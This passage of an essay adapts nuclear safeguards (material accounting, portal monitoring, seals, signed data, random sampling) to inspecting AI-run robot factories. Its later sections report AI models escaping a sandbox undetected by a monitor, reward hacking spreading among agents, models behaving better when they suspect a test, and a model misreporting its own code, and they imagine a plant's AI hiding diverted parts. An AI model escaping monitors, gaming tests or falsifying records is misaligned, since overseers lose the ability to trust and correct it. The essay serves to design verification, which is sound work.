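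Some reports gave the wrong location for the plutonium. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), for example, placed it in the reprocessing plant on the same site. That plant had a separate shortfall. In 2003 Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than was estimated to be in the spent fuel it received. Japan later attributed all but 59 kg to waste and radioactive decay. The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*.

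### Cleaning out the gloveboxes

After the publicity, PNC agreed to shut down the fuel plant, recover the powder and replace equipment. This cost $100 million. In November 1996, PNC announced that less than 10 kg was still unaccounted for.

Dismantling the old equipment took until 2000. *Dismantling of Gloveboxes for MOX Fuel Fabrication by a Glovebox Dismantling Facility* (Uematsu, Kashiro and Tobita, 2002) describes eight steel gloveboxes, each 3 meters long, 3 meters high and 1 meter wide, with machinery filling almost all the space inside. Workers reaching in through the gloves could not scrape out all the powder, and up to about 1 kg remained in a box. The operator built a room for cutting up the boxes, with a robot arm and three manipulators, but people in air-supplied suits still did about 80% of the work. Each box took 50 to 100 working days.

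Hold-up continued to affect the accounts. *Data*, a page from Takagi's organization, CNIC, shows that Tokai's fuel fabrication facility appeared to gain 11.8 kg of plutonium in 2004. Most of this was old powder stuck in gloveboxes. The operator added the powder to the books once it had instruments to measure it.

The inspections changed as well. Under the older routine, the plant stopped for two days every month while staff put everything except the hold-up into containers for inspectors to check. *Integrated Safeguards (IS) for MOX Fuel Facilities*, by Asano, Takahashi and colleagues, describes a plan to replace these visits with fewer than ten a year, on random dates and with 30 minutes' notice. Two inspectors would come for a day while the plant kept running. This would reduce the work from 154 inspector-days a year to 20, not counting the annual stocktaking. But inspectors would check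 the hold-up only at the annual stocktaking and between production runs.

### What automation had to do with it

Powder sticks to surfaces in any plant, which makes material harder to account for. Tokai also had between 100 and 150 kg of plutonium in scrap from decades of research and production, some of it so impure that the measurement error was 10–50%. Automation caused neither this problem nor the basic 1% error in measuring large amounts of material.

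Automation made the hold-up harder to clean up and measure. Machines filled the gloveboxes, so people could not reach many of the surfaces where powder settled. The steel also absorbed gamma rays on their way to the detectors. Wenz and colleagues had to judge by eye how much metal was in the way, and this was their largest source of error. Workers handling the powder by hand might have wiped up more of it as they went, although they would have received more radiation.

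On the other hand, the automated records revealed the gap almost immediately, and PNC responded by building a better automated line with a system for recovering powder. There was no hand-operated plant of the same size to compare it with, so nobody can say how much of the 70 kg was due to automation. The designers seem to have concentrated on production and left too little room for cleaning and measurement. An automated factory that handles no powder could have the same fault, for instance if parts piled up inside machines that nobody could open.

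At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a pipe leaked for months into a shielded cell that people did not enter. By the time anyone confirmed the leak in 2005, 83 cubic meters of liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium had escaped. Several safety instruments were not working properly, and the first warning came from the accounting staff. Accounting took about eight months to reveal the leak, even though the plant's operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational.

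### Counting actuators in a robot factory

A factory that assembles robots has one advantage over a plutonium plant, which is that its parts come in whole numbers. Suppose inspectors choose to track actuators, the units of motor and gearbox that move a robot's joints. In a year, a factory receives 300,000 of them and declares 10,000 humanoid robots with 28 actuators each. Inspectors verify 6,000 more as scrap. If the shelves are empty at the start and end of the year, the balance is:

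300,000 − (10,000 × 28) − 6,000 = 14,000 actuators unaccounted for

The missing actuators are enough for 500 more robots of the same kind, or for 7,000 gun mounts with two joints each. Inspectors can use the balance to put an upper limit on what the plant could have made with them, but not to identify the product.

This accounting also can't show that anyone made anything, because the records could be wrong. Suppose an agreement set the detection goal at 100 robots, or 2,800 actuators. The formula used for plutonium would then limit the standard deviation of the count to about 850 actuators, or 0.3% of the number received. A factory that scans a serial number on every part should be able to stay within that limit if the scans aren't falsified.

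An operator who wanted to hide the 14,000 could do it in several ways.

An operator could hide missing actuators by overstating the scrap. If the books showed 20,000 scrapped actuators instead of 6,000, nothing would seem to be missing. Inspectors would therefore need to see the scrap, record the serial numbers and watch it being crushed. They would also open a few actuators first, because the operator could feed the crusher empty housings.

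It could also exaggerate how many actuators each robot needs. Declaring 29 instead of 28 would account for 10,000 of the missing 14,000. Taking apart a few randomly chosen finished robots would expose this.

An operator can also hide a shortage by making its stock look larger than it is. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another facility during an inspection and replacing real items with dummies. A company with two robot factories could truck the same pallets of actuators from one to the other ahead of the inspectors. To prevent this, the inspectors would have to count both stocks on the same day or seal the first until they had counted the second.

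Finally, some actuators may still be inside the factory, in robots the plant built for itself, half-finished robots on the line and spares in repair carts. These are all legitimate, but they are easy to miss or count twice. They correspond to the hold-up at Tokai, and inspectors would have to stop the line to find them all.

Inspectors should count the stock by hand or with their own scanners, even when a company suspects its own AI system and gives them full access, because that system may control the stock records and the robots that fetch the crates.

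### Watching the gates of missile plants

Inspectors can also get reliable figures by watching what passes through the gates. The United States and the Soviet Union did this at two missile plants under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned a class of missiles that included the Soviet SS-20, but the Soviet Union was still assembling a permitted missile, the SS-25, at a plant in Votkinsk. The two missiles had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and railcars, so the Americans worried that an SS-20 might leave the plant in an SS-25's canister.

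Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years from July 1988. The Soviet inspectors watched a former rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah. They could patrol the perimeter and check vehicles coming out, but could not enter the plant, according to an official history reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. They inspected any vehicle carrying a missile stage, along with cargo declared to be more than 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter.

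The clearest difference between the two missiles was the length of the second stage, 2.87 meters on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25. At Votkinsk, the Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan that could measure the stage inside a closed railcar. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year and look at the missile inside.

CargoScan was not ready until early 1990, more than a year after the inspectors arrived, and the two sides then disagreed about how to use it. On March 9, after a railcar had waited eight days, Soviet officials moved it out of the American area without a scan and let two more leave the same way. The Americans had the first canister opened and checked the other two railcars by hand, and the US secretary of state protested. The machine was in use by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The right to open canisters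 was a useful fallback while the two sides disagreed about the scanner.

The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* notes that START, a treaty on long-range missiles, later extended the American mission at Votkinsk. START limited the number of mobile missiles instead of banning them, so inspectors had to count those leaving the plant. Each missile also had a unique number, which inspectors could compare with the declared stock at missile bases. American inspectors stayed until the treaty expired in December 2009.

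### Watching the gates of a robot factory

Portal monitoring would suit an automated factory in some ways. Inspectors wouldn't need light, air or walkways inside the building, and the operator could keep its production methods secret. With few workers coming and going, nearly all traffic through the gate would be freight. A factory making 10,000 robots a year would ship only about 27 a day.

But a missile is large, so inspectors in Utah could ignore anything much smaller. A robot's parts fit in a box. If an actuator weighs 1.5 kg, the 14,000 missing ones weigh 21 tonnes, or about one truckload. Inspectors who missed a single truck in a year could miss all of them, and they would have to check small vans as well. They would also need to check deliveries, because a material balance counts what enters as well as what leaves, while the INF inspectors looked only for banned products leaving.

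Inspectors at the gate would learn nothing about robots that never left the plant. A plant could use undeclared robots to extend itself, or keep them in a basement for later use. It could also send designs and programs to another site over the internet. So inspectors would have to count stock inside the plant as well as check what passes through the gate.

The other problem is cost, since 30 inspectors per plant would mean 150,000 people for the 5,000 lights-out plants assumed earlier. The parties to an agreement could afford this for a few of the largest or most dangerous plants. The rest would need weighbridges and scanners that run unattended and are protected against tampering.

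### Totals from suppliers

The balance for a robot factory is reliable only if the figure for receipts is accurate. If the operator never records a delivery, the balance won't show when actuators from it go missing. Inspectors can check the receipts against the suppliers' sales records, which the operator doesn't control. Suppose three actuator makers report shipping 320,000 units to the factory, but the factory declares only 300,000. The other 20,000 would be enough for about 700 robots, and inspectors could learn of them without visiting the factory.

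Nuclear inspectors make the same comparison and call the result the shipper/receiver difference. The gap at Tokai's reprocessing plant was one such difference, and it lasted for decades because the shippers had estimated the plutonium in spent fuel instead of measuring it. Actuator makers' figures should be more accurate because they count what they sell.

Inspectors could also use suppliers' figures to look for undeclared factories. They would add up all the actuators sold in the world and subtract those in declared robots, spare parts and stock. The remainder would set an upper limit on what hidden factories could have built. The IFR's figures imply that companies installed about 600,000 industrial robots worldwide in 2025. At six actuators each, those robots would contain 3.6 million. With a 1% error in the total, inspectors could be confident of noticing missing actuators only if there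 were more than about 118,000 of them, enough for more than 4,000 humanoids. They would find a large secret robot industry this way but could easily miss a small plant.

A part is useful to track if it is necessary to the product, hard to replace and made by few companies. Advanced AI chips meet all three conditions, and precision gearboxes may come fairly close. Ordinary motors do not meet them, because washing machines, cars and power tools also use them. Inspectors could track two or three kinds of parts at once, so that an operator would have to find a hidden source for each.

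Suppliers' records are an independent check on a facility's records only if somebody different keeps them. If copies of the same AI model did the bookkeeping at both companies, they might make the same false entry. Customs declarations, bank payments and freight companies' weight records would help, since an AI system would have to falsify all of them consistently.

### Recycled and homemade parts

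A factory can recover actuators from old robots. If it takes back 1,000 worn-out humanoids with 28 actuators each, and 80% of the actuators still work, it gains 22,400 parts, enough for 800 new robots. None of these parts would appear in that year's sales figures. Inspectors would therefore have to count every returned robot as a delivery and the parts from every dismantled one as stock, and they would need to know how many robots customers still had. Serial numbers would help unless someone forged the labels.

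Materials are harder to account for in factories that make their own inputs. FANUC, for example, makes motors as well as robots. When a plant buys copper, steel and magnets instead of actuators, inspectors have to weigh bulk materials, and they face the same kind of measurement errors as with plutonium. Suppose each actuator contains half a kilogram of copper, so that 300,000 of them use 150 tonnes. With a 1% error, inspectors could be confident of detecting a loss only if it reached about 5 tonnes, enough copper for the actuators in 350 robots. The operator could also buy more copper almost anywhere.

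For this reason, nuclear safeguards have a formal starting point. Full inspection procedures begin when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, and they don't cover mining. An agreement on robots would also need a starting point, and the best one is probably a part that can still be counted and that few factories can make. Any plant that makes the part for itself would have to declare it separately. At a site that turned ore into finished robots, the part would never pass through the gate, so inspectors would have to set up measuring points between workshops.

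### How growth shortens the interval between visits

Annual stocktaking works tolerably for an industry that changes slowly. In a fast-growing one, much of what exists is too new for inspectors to have counted. If output has been doubling every *T* months for a long time, then the share of all units ever made that inspectors have not seen, *t* months after their last visit, is:

share = 1 − 2<sup>−t/T</sup>

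| Doubling time of output | Share of all units made since a visit 12 months ago | Longest interval that keeps this share below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1/2 | About 8 weeks |
| 6 months | 3/4 | About 4 weeks |
| 3 months | 15/16 | About 2 weeks |

The first row matches Forethought's estimate for the start of an industrial explosion, and the second matches the fourfold yearly growth that Plan A's cap allows. Even under that agreement, inspectors who came once a year would find that three quarters of all the robots ever made had been built since their last visit. Monthly visits would let them keep up, but that is about five times as often as the IAEA visits its sites.

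Even with more frequent visits, the number of robots that could go missing undetected would grow with a factory's output. If its count has a standard deviation of 1%, inspectors can be confident of detecting a loss of 3.3% of output, or about 330 robots at a factory that makes 10,000 a year. If output quadruples every year, the factory will make 640,000 robots a year after three years, and 3.3% of that is about 21,000, more than twice its original output. If 100 hidden robots were dangerous at the start, they would presumably still be dangerous then, so inspectors would need to count 64 times more accurately to keep detecting a loss of 330.

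Hidden robots could also multiply, unlike stolen plutonium. With enough materials and machine tools, 500 undeclared robots might build more, and if their number doubled every three months, there would be 8,000 by the next annual visit. Robots are unlikely to manage this soon because they would need chips and motors from outside suppliers, but microbes in an automated laboratory can already multiply from a sample so small that nobody would notice it was missing.

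## Monitoring between visits with cameras, seals and instruments

Even with monthly visits, a plant spends most of the year without an inspector in it. Nuclear inspectors cover the time between visits with seals, cameras and unattended radiation detectors. They use these to maintain what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nothing has changed since the last check. If inspectors count the actuators in a storeroom in March, seal the door and find the seal intact in April, they don't have to count again. If the seal is broken, they have to recount, and they may never learn what happened since March.

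### Seals and cameras

A seal shows whether someone has opened a hatch or container, but it can't keep out anyone with a pair of cutters. The IAEA has used the same basic type since the 1960s, a coin-sized copper and brass cap that closes a loop of wire around the hatch or container. According to IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022), each seal has unique markings on its inside surfaces, and inspectors cut it off and take it to Vienna to check them. Inspectors can check a newer seal, made of aluminum and polycarbonate, on site. They take three reference photographs when attaching it and compare them with new ones at the next visit. In 2021 the IAEA checked about 27,900 seals, including more than 17,000 with no electronics.

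Some seals also record when somebody opened them. An article from the late 1990s in Nuclear Engineering International described one with a loop of optical fiber that logs the time and length of every opening. When inspectors pair it with a camera, plant staff can remove and reattach the seal without an inspector there. This would be useful in an automated factory, where a technician may need to reach a failed motor at night. The article also points out that inspectors have to examine the container and the wire as well as the seal.

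In a lights-out factory, seals would work best on things that should stay as they are, such as a spare production line, a cabinet of molds or the door to an unused basement. They are little help with machines that run all day.

Cameras can cover the moving parts of the plant. The IAEA's cameras have long-lasting batteries and built-in data protection, and they run continuously so that inspectors can check for undeclared access to material and misuse of the facility. Cameras in a dark hall would need their own lamps or infrared sensors. An operator would want a say in where the cameras point, because they record everything in view, and the negotiation could leave parts of the hall uncovered.

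### Detectors built into the plutonium line at Tokai

The automated plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, where powder built up inside the gloveboxes, is also the closest precedent for monitoring a factory that people rarely enter. *Smart unattended systems for plutonium safeguards* explains why the detectors had to go into the production line. Inspectors normally have a sample taken off the line and carried to a measuring station. But Tokai's robots used special containers that were hard to remove from the line, and people generally could not be in the area while the plant was handling plutonium.

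PNC, the plant's operator, had been working with the Los Alamos laboratory since 1986. *Achievement of safeguards development at the plutonium fuel production facility* describes this work as voluntary cooperation that became a formal agreement with the US Department of Energy in 1988. The engineers sized the detectors to fit the robots and the amounts of fuel they carried, so that measurements could be part of normal production.

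These detectors work because plutonium gives off neutrons, which pass through steel. Some of its isotopes split spontaneously and release several neutrons almost at once. A ring of detector tubes around a container counts how often neutrons arrive together, which separates plutonium from most of the background. If inspectors know the mix of isotopes, they can calculate the plutonium's mass without opening the container. The method needs no light and no person nearby, but it has no equivalent for motors or aluminum brackets, which give off nothing that would distinguish them from the rest of the factory.

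PNC had helped develop the instruments that would check its own declarations, so an inspector could reasonably question whether the data were genuine. The developers built authentication into the systems so that independent inspectors could use the data. Ohtani, Takahashi and colleagues report that the IAEA and Japan's nuclear safety authority used the systems jointly. Authenticating shared instruments generally involves sealing the electronics, testing the detector with a radioactive source whose strength the inspectors already know, and comparing some of the results with separate measurements.

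The Tokai systems show that inspectors can get useful measurements from a line they can't approach. But the operator cooperated, and the robots followed fixed routines. Nobody at the time had to consider whether the software moving the containers might divert some of them on its own initiative.

### How signed data work

Modern instruments can also protect their readings with a digital signature. The instrument holds a secret key inside a tamper-indicating case. For each reading, it uses the key to compute a code from the value, the time and a running number. The inspector has a matching public key, which can check the code but can't produce one. The check fails if anyone changes the reading on the way, and a missing reading leaves a gap in the running numbers.

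Signing, unlike encryption, leaves the data readable. An operator may prefer signing alone, because it can then confirm that a sensor is sending weights and temperatures and not the operator's trade secrets. If the data leave the site over a public network, the operator may want encryption as well. In the 1990s, the IAEA tested a system in Switzerland in which two cameras and two electronic seals sent authenticated and encrypted data to Vienna by satellite.

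A valid signature proves that a particular instrument produced a reading and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the instrument was measuring the right thing. For example, a signed photograph of an empty corridor is good evidence about the corridor but not about the hall next door.

### Instruments that depend on the plant

Even an instrument that reports accurately depends on whoever installs it, powers it, cleans and repairs it, and carries its data out of the building. In an automated plant, the cheapest arrangement is to let the plant do all of this. Robots would wipe the lenses, the building's network would carry the images, and the maintenance software would decide when to replace a sensor. An AI system that ran the plant would then have some control over what inspectors learned about it, which is how the sensors in Christiano's story failed.

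The best-known real case is Stuxnet, ordinary malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It had infected control equipment at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where it made centrifuges run outside their safe limits while the operators saw normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. The plant's engineers were competent and had every reason to want accurate information, but their readings came through the same system that was doing the damage.

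IAEA cameras at Natanz, which were not installed to detect sabotage, recorded workers removing roughly 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges and bringing in new ones between late 2009 and early 2010. Inspectors could not tell from the footage what had gone wrong, and it is uncertain how many of the centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed, because they often broke down even without sabotage. But inspectors in Vienna knew that something unusual was happening, even though the plant's own screens had shown nothing wrong.

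Natanz is an encouraging example for a company that suspects its own AI system. A few cameras separate from the control system recorded the physical result of a deception they were never meant to detect, because a thousand large machines went out through the door. Cameras like these might show nothing unusual if an AI system changed only a robot's program.

### What the IAEA lost in Iran

Monitoring also fails when the host switches it off. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran let the IAEA monitor much more than its uranium, including workshops that made centrifuge parts. In February 2021, Iran began to withdraw from this monitoring. For a while, the cameras kept running, but Iran held on to the recordings.

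Iran removed the cameras from a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts after the site was sabotaged in June 2021. That September, Iran agreed to let the IAEA service its equipment, but kept inspectors out of the workshop. The Jerusalem Post quotes Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, as saying in November that this one missing site prevented the agency from restoring surveillance across all the Iranian locations covered by the deal. If inspectors can't watch one workshop, they can't be sure of the total number of parts, however well they watch the others.

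In June 2022, Iran decided to remove all the equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) lists what it lost track of:

- how many centrifuges Iran had made and still had
- the same for rotors, the tubes that spin inside centrifuges, and for bellows, the flexible sections that join parts of a rotor
- heavy water, which some reactors need
- uranium ore concentrate

The agency says it "will not be possible to restore" this knowledge. If inspectors returned, they could count every centrifuge Iran showed them, but they would have no independent record of how many Iran had made in the meantime. Production records and interviews might narrow the range, but that evidence would all come from the party under inspection.

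Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors could measure the uranium at Iran's declared plants. The agency stopped verification when Israel began its attacks that month, and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors (IAEA, 2026). In February 2026, according to PBS, the agency could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that by November 13, 2026, inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed facilities or seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025.

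Inspectors might eventually recover the uranium figures, because they can weigh and analyze the material if they find it. Figures for centrifuge parts are harder to recover because the parts are fairly small, easy to move, and show little sign of when they were made. Much the same is true of a robot factory's products. A plant that makes 10,000 robots a year could make about 1,150 during a six-week gap in monitoring. Sales records from the actuator makers would set an upper limit on that number, whereas the IAEA has no such limit for Iran's rotors.

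An agreement should therefore specify what happens when monitoring stops. It could require the plant to halt production until the instruments are working again, or to pay for a full recount. A halt is an expensive response to a dead battery, but without such a rule the operator gains from every interruption, whoever caused it.

### Defenses and what they cost

Inspectors can depend less on the plant by owning and installing the instruments and supplying their own power. Nuclear Engineering International describes a data recorder for up to eight radiation detectors that can run on its battery for at least three months, much longer than the gap between monthly visits. Inspectors would also want their own link out of the building, so that they would know within minutes if an instrument stopped, and a rule that only their own staff could repair it. Since the company would be letting outsiders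 place a transmitter inside its factory, it would be sensible for it to ask for the right to examine the equipment before installation.

The upkeep grows with the number of instruments. Suppose that each of the 5,000 lights-out plants assumed earlier needed only 20 instruments, far fewer than Rokkasho has, and that each instrument failed once in five years. Inspectors would face 20,000 failures a year, or about 55 a day. They would need overlapping instruments, so that one failure did not leave a gap in the record, and enough technicians to make repairs promptly. Almost all of the failures would be accidental, so inspectors would be tempted to assume that all of them were.

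Inspectors could also measure several physical quantities that have to agree with each other. The robot-arm plant described earlier declared 20 hours of work a day but used the remaining four to make gun mounts. Suppose its line draws 400 kilowatts while working and 100 kilowatts while idle. The declared schedule would use 8,400 kilowatt-hours a day, but running the line for all 24 hours would use 9,600, or 14% more. An ordinary electricity meter would easily detect the difference. The cooling system would also have to remove more heat, and the extra motors would have to come through the gate.

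Any one of these signs could have an innocent explanation, such as an overnight machine test. Inspectors would have a much stronger case if electricity use, heat and deliveries all showed activity during the same four hours. The measurements would still not identify the product. The comparison also works best in a plant with a steady routine, because nobody may know the normal power use of a factory that changes products every week.

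Checking some measurements by hand protects against errors that affect all the automatic ones. Suppose a weighing station at the gate records a false weight for one crate in ten. If inspectors reweigh 22 randomly chosen crates on their own scales, they have a 90% chance of finding at least one false record. If only one record in a hundred is false, they need to reweigh about 230 crates for the same chance. Hand checks are good for finding large or frequent falsification but slow to find rare cases. They also depend on inspectors choosing the crates themselves, late enough that nobody can prepare.

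Unannounced visits let inspectors check whether the instruments can be trusted. An inspector who arrives without warning can see whether the camera shows the hall accurately, whether the meter matches a portable one, and whether the seals are in place. The plan for Japan's fuel plants combined such visits with instruments that kept running between them, so inspectors could reasonably visit less often and still have grounds to trust the instruments.

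### Who looks at the pictures

Inspectors have more footage than they can easily watch. If each of the 5,000 plants had 20 cameras taking one picture every five minutes, they would produce about 29 million pictures a day. At three seconds per picture, looking at all of them would take 4,000 people working six hours a day.

By the late 1990s the IAEA was testing digital cameras that could detect changes in a scene. IAEA Bulletin describes machine learning as the basis for the agency's next generation of review software, which would let inspectors get through footage more efficiently. The agency says it aims to automate routine work and support human decisions. Such software works well in a storage hall where nothing should move. In a hall full of moving robots, it would have to identify what the machines were doing, and its operator would probably turn to a general AI model for that.

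AI companies already monitor their own systems, typically by having one advanced AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

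The Chinese news site ifeng reported on one of the institute's tests, in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The model still refused to try in 64% of runs, so at most about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

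This is only loosely comparable to a factory, where stealing a pallet of motors takes physical work that several instruments can record. But the result is still a reason not to rely on logs alone, especially if only an AI system reads them.

### How cheating spread among AI agents

An AI reviewer might go easy on another copy of the same model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, about 80% of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

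When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' work, where each piece was labeled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. When the file contained a cheat that the check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which was another copy of the same model. It approved only one of 172 cheats. This is encouraging for the use of AI reviewers, though these cheats were plainly visible in short programs and nobody had trained the model to hide them. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, almost always labeled as rejected by the reviewer, cheated as well, so catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it.

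In another experiment, a one-line notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came before the cheat was accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the agents in those networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

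Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Nobody has tested whether agents that run a factory would copy a false stock count as readily as these agents copied bad code. If they did, a false count that passed inspection could do more harm than an uninspected one, because the plant's other agents would have a record of what inspectors accept. Inspectors should therefore keep their results out of files those agents read, and have any false records they find corrected.

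The experiments also suggest that an inspectorate should be careful about how much it tells the plant. In the teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the sentence was removed and the file was empty. An operator needs to know the rules of an inspection, but not which crates inspectors will open or which hour of footage they will watch.

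### Models that suspect a test

Human factory managers tidy up before an inspection, and AI models can also recognize when somebody is examining them. ifeng reports that in 96% of runs in one of the UK institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

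Awareness of a possible test does not always change a model's behavior, so the 96% does not measure deception. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to deception by using tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2's automated audit scored high on this measure, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

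In another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a small test of this, giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

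peralice also nearly dismissed some genuine cheating. The automatic grader had flagged several runs, but Fable's own account of its work was convincing enough that the grader seemed to be at fault. On a closer look, Fable had described numbers that differed from the ones in its code. An inspector who asks a plant's AI system to explain an alarm could make the same mistake, and would do better to go and look at the machine.

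### Announced inspections of an AI-run plant

Neither Vaid nor the UK institute tested an AI system running a plant, and factories differ greatly from the software tasks they used. Still, the results give inspectors a reason to doubt what they see on an announced visit, because an AI system that behaves well during the visit may behave differently the following week. An unannounced visit gives the system less warning, but the system will still detect the inspectors as soon as they open the gate or ask it to shut down a line.

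Inspectors can get around this by having instruments record every shift and, once the shifts are over, choosing at random which ones to examine. The AI system can't behave differently during the inspected shifts because inspectors haven't chosen them yet.

Suppose a plant's AI system diverted parts in 34% of normal shifts but in only 7% of shifts when it thought inspectors were testing it, and that inspectors always recognized the diversion. Inspectors watching ten announced shifts would have a 48% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If they instead checked the records of ten past shifts, the chance would be under 2%. The system might work out that any shift could be checked and always behave as though it were under inspection. Diversions would then fall to 7% of shifts, which is still about one every two weeks in a plant running one shift a day.

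The same approach would work for the AI reviewer. Inspectors could have people check a random 1% of the pictures, which would take about 40 people instead of the 4,000 needed to check them all. They could also slip in staged pictures of violations and count how many the reviewer missed. The reviewer should be a different model from the one that runs the plant and should have no access to the plant's messages or files. Even if it inferred that some pictures were tests, it couldn't treat those pictures differently without being able to tell which ones they were.

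## Working out what a product is and what it can do

Cameras and meters can show that a line ran when it should have been idle, and parts totals can show that motors are missing, but inspectors have to examine the products to learn what the line makes. If they take an air conditioner from the end of a declared line, they might want to know whether it is the declared model, whether it contains anything extra, or what someone could use it for.

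Checking the model is fairly easy if inspectors have a reference unit. At Votkinsk, inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by a 20-centimeter difference in the length of one stage. Ruling out extra contents takes much more work. A small radio could be anywhere in the machine, so inspectors have to account for everything inside it. Even with a complete list of contents, they may not recognize every possible use. A drone that delivers medicine can carry a grenade of the same weight. Thousands of air conditioners switching on at once could overload a local power grid, even if each one is the model the operator declared.

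### How many units to examine

Suppose a warehouse holds 10,000 finished units, some of them altered, and inspectors pick a sample at random. Let *N* be the number of units, *r* the number of altered ones and *n* the size of the sample. Any one altered unit escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>r</sup>. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of finding none, they can set this equal to 0.05 and solve for the sample size:

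n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/r</sup>)

| Altered units among 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of picking at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 30 |
| 100 | About 295 |
| 10 | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The IAEA also uses an approximate formula to calculate sample sizes. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr, reports that the exact formula would save IAEA inspectors at most three samples in any case that matters for safeguards.

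Inspectors can't know how many units an operator has altered, so they have to decide how many would be dangerous. If a hidden function does harm only when 1,000 robots act together, opening a sample of 30 is enough. If a single altered unit could do serious damage, sampling is almost useless and inspectors need a test they can run on every unit.

Inspectors also have to recognize an altered unit when they examine it. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) calculates the chance of selecting an altered item separately from the chance of identifying it. If an examination identifies only half of the altered units it covers, inspectors need to examine about 590 units instead of 295 to find one of the 100 altered units. If only one unit is altered, examining all 10,000 gives them at most a 50% chance of finding it.

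Nuclear inspectors deal with this by combining rough and precise instruments. In an invented but realistic example from Bevill and colleagues, they check 44 of 500 cylinders of enriched uranium: 25 with an instrument that has a 15% error, 12 with one that has a 2% error and 7 with one that has a 0.1% error. The rough instrument can expose an operator who has emptied a few cylinders, while the precise ones can reveal small thefts from each of hundreds. Even so, an operator who divided the theft cleverly between enriched and depleted uranium would face only an 11% chance of detection, which makes 95% a demanding goal by comparison.

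The formula works only if every unit is equally likely to be sampled, so inspectors have to choose the units themselves, after the plant has made them. If an operator knows in advance that inspectors will open every 34th unit, it can leave those units alone and alter any of the others. Inspectors would still open 294 units, but their chance of finding an altered one would fall from about 95% to zero. Inspectors should draw the random numbers on their own device and keep the chosen units in sight until the units are on the workbench. They also need to choose before the goods leave the site, or have the right to call units back from customers.

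### From the scale to the workbench

Weighing is the cheapest examination, and a scale at the end of the line could check every unit. But if an air conditioner weighs 30 kg and the weight normally varies by 50 grams, a 5-gram circuit board won't stand out. An operator could also drill out some metal to offset a heavier addition.

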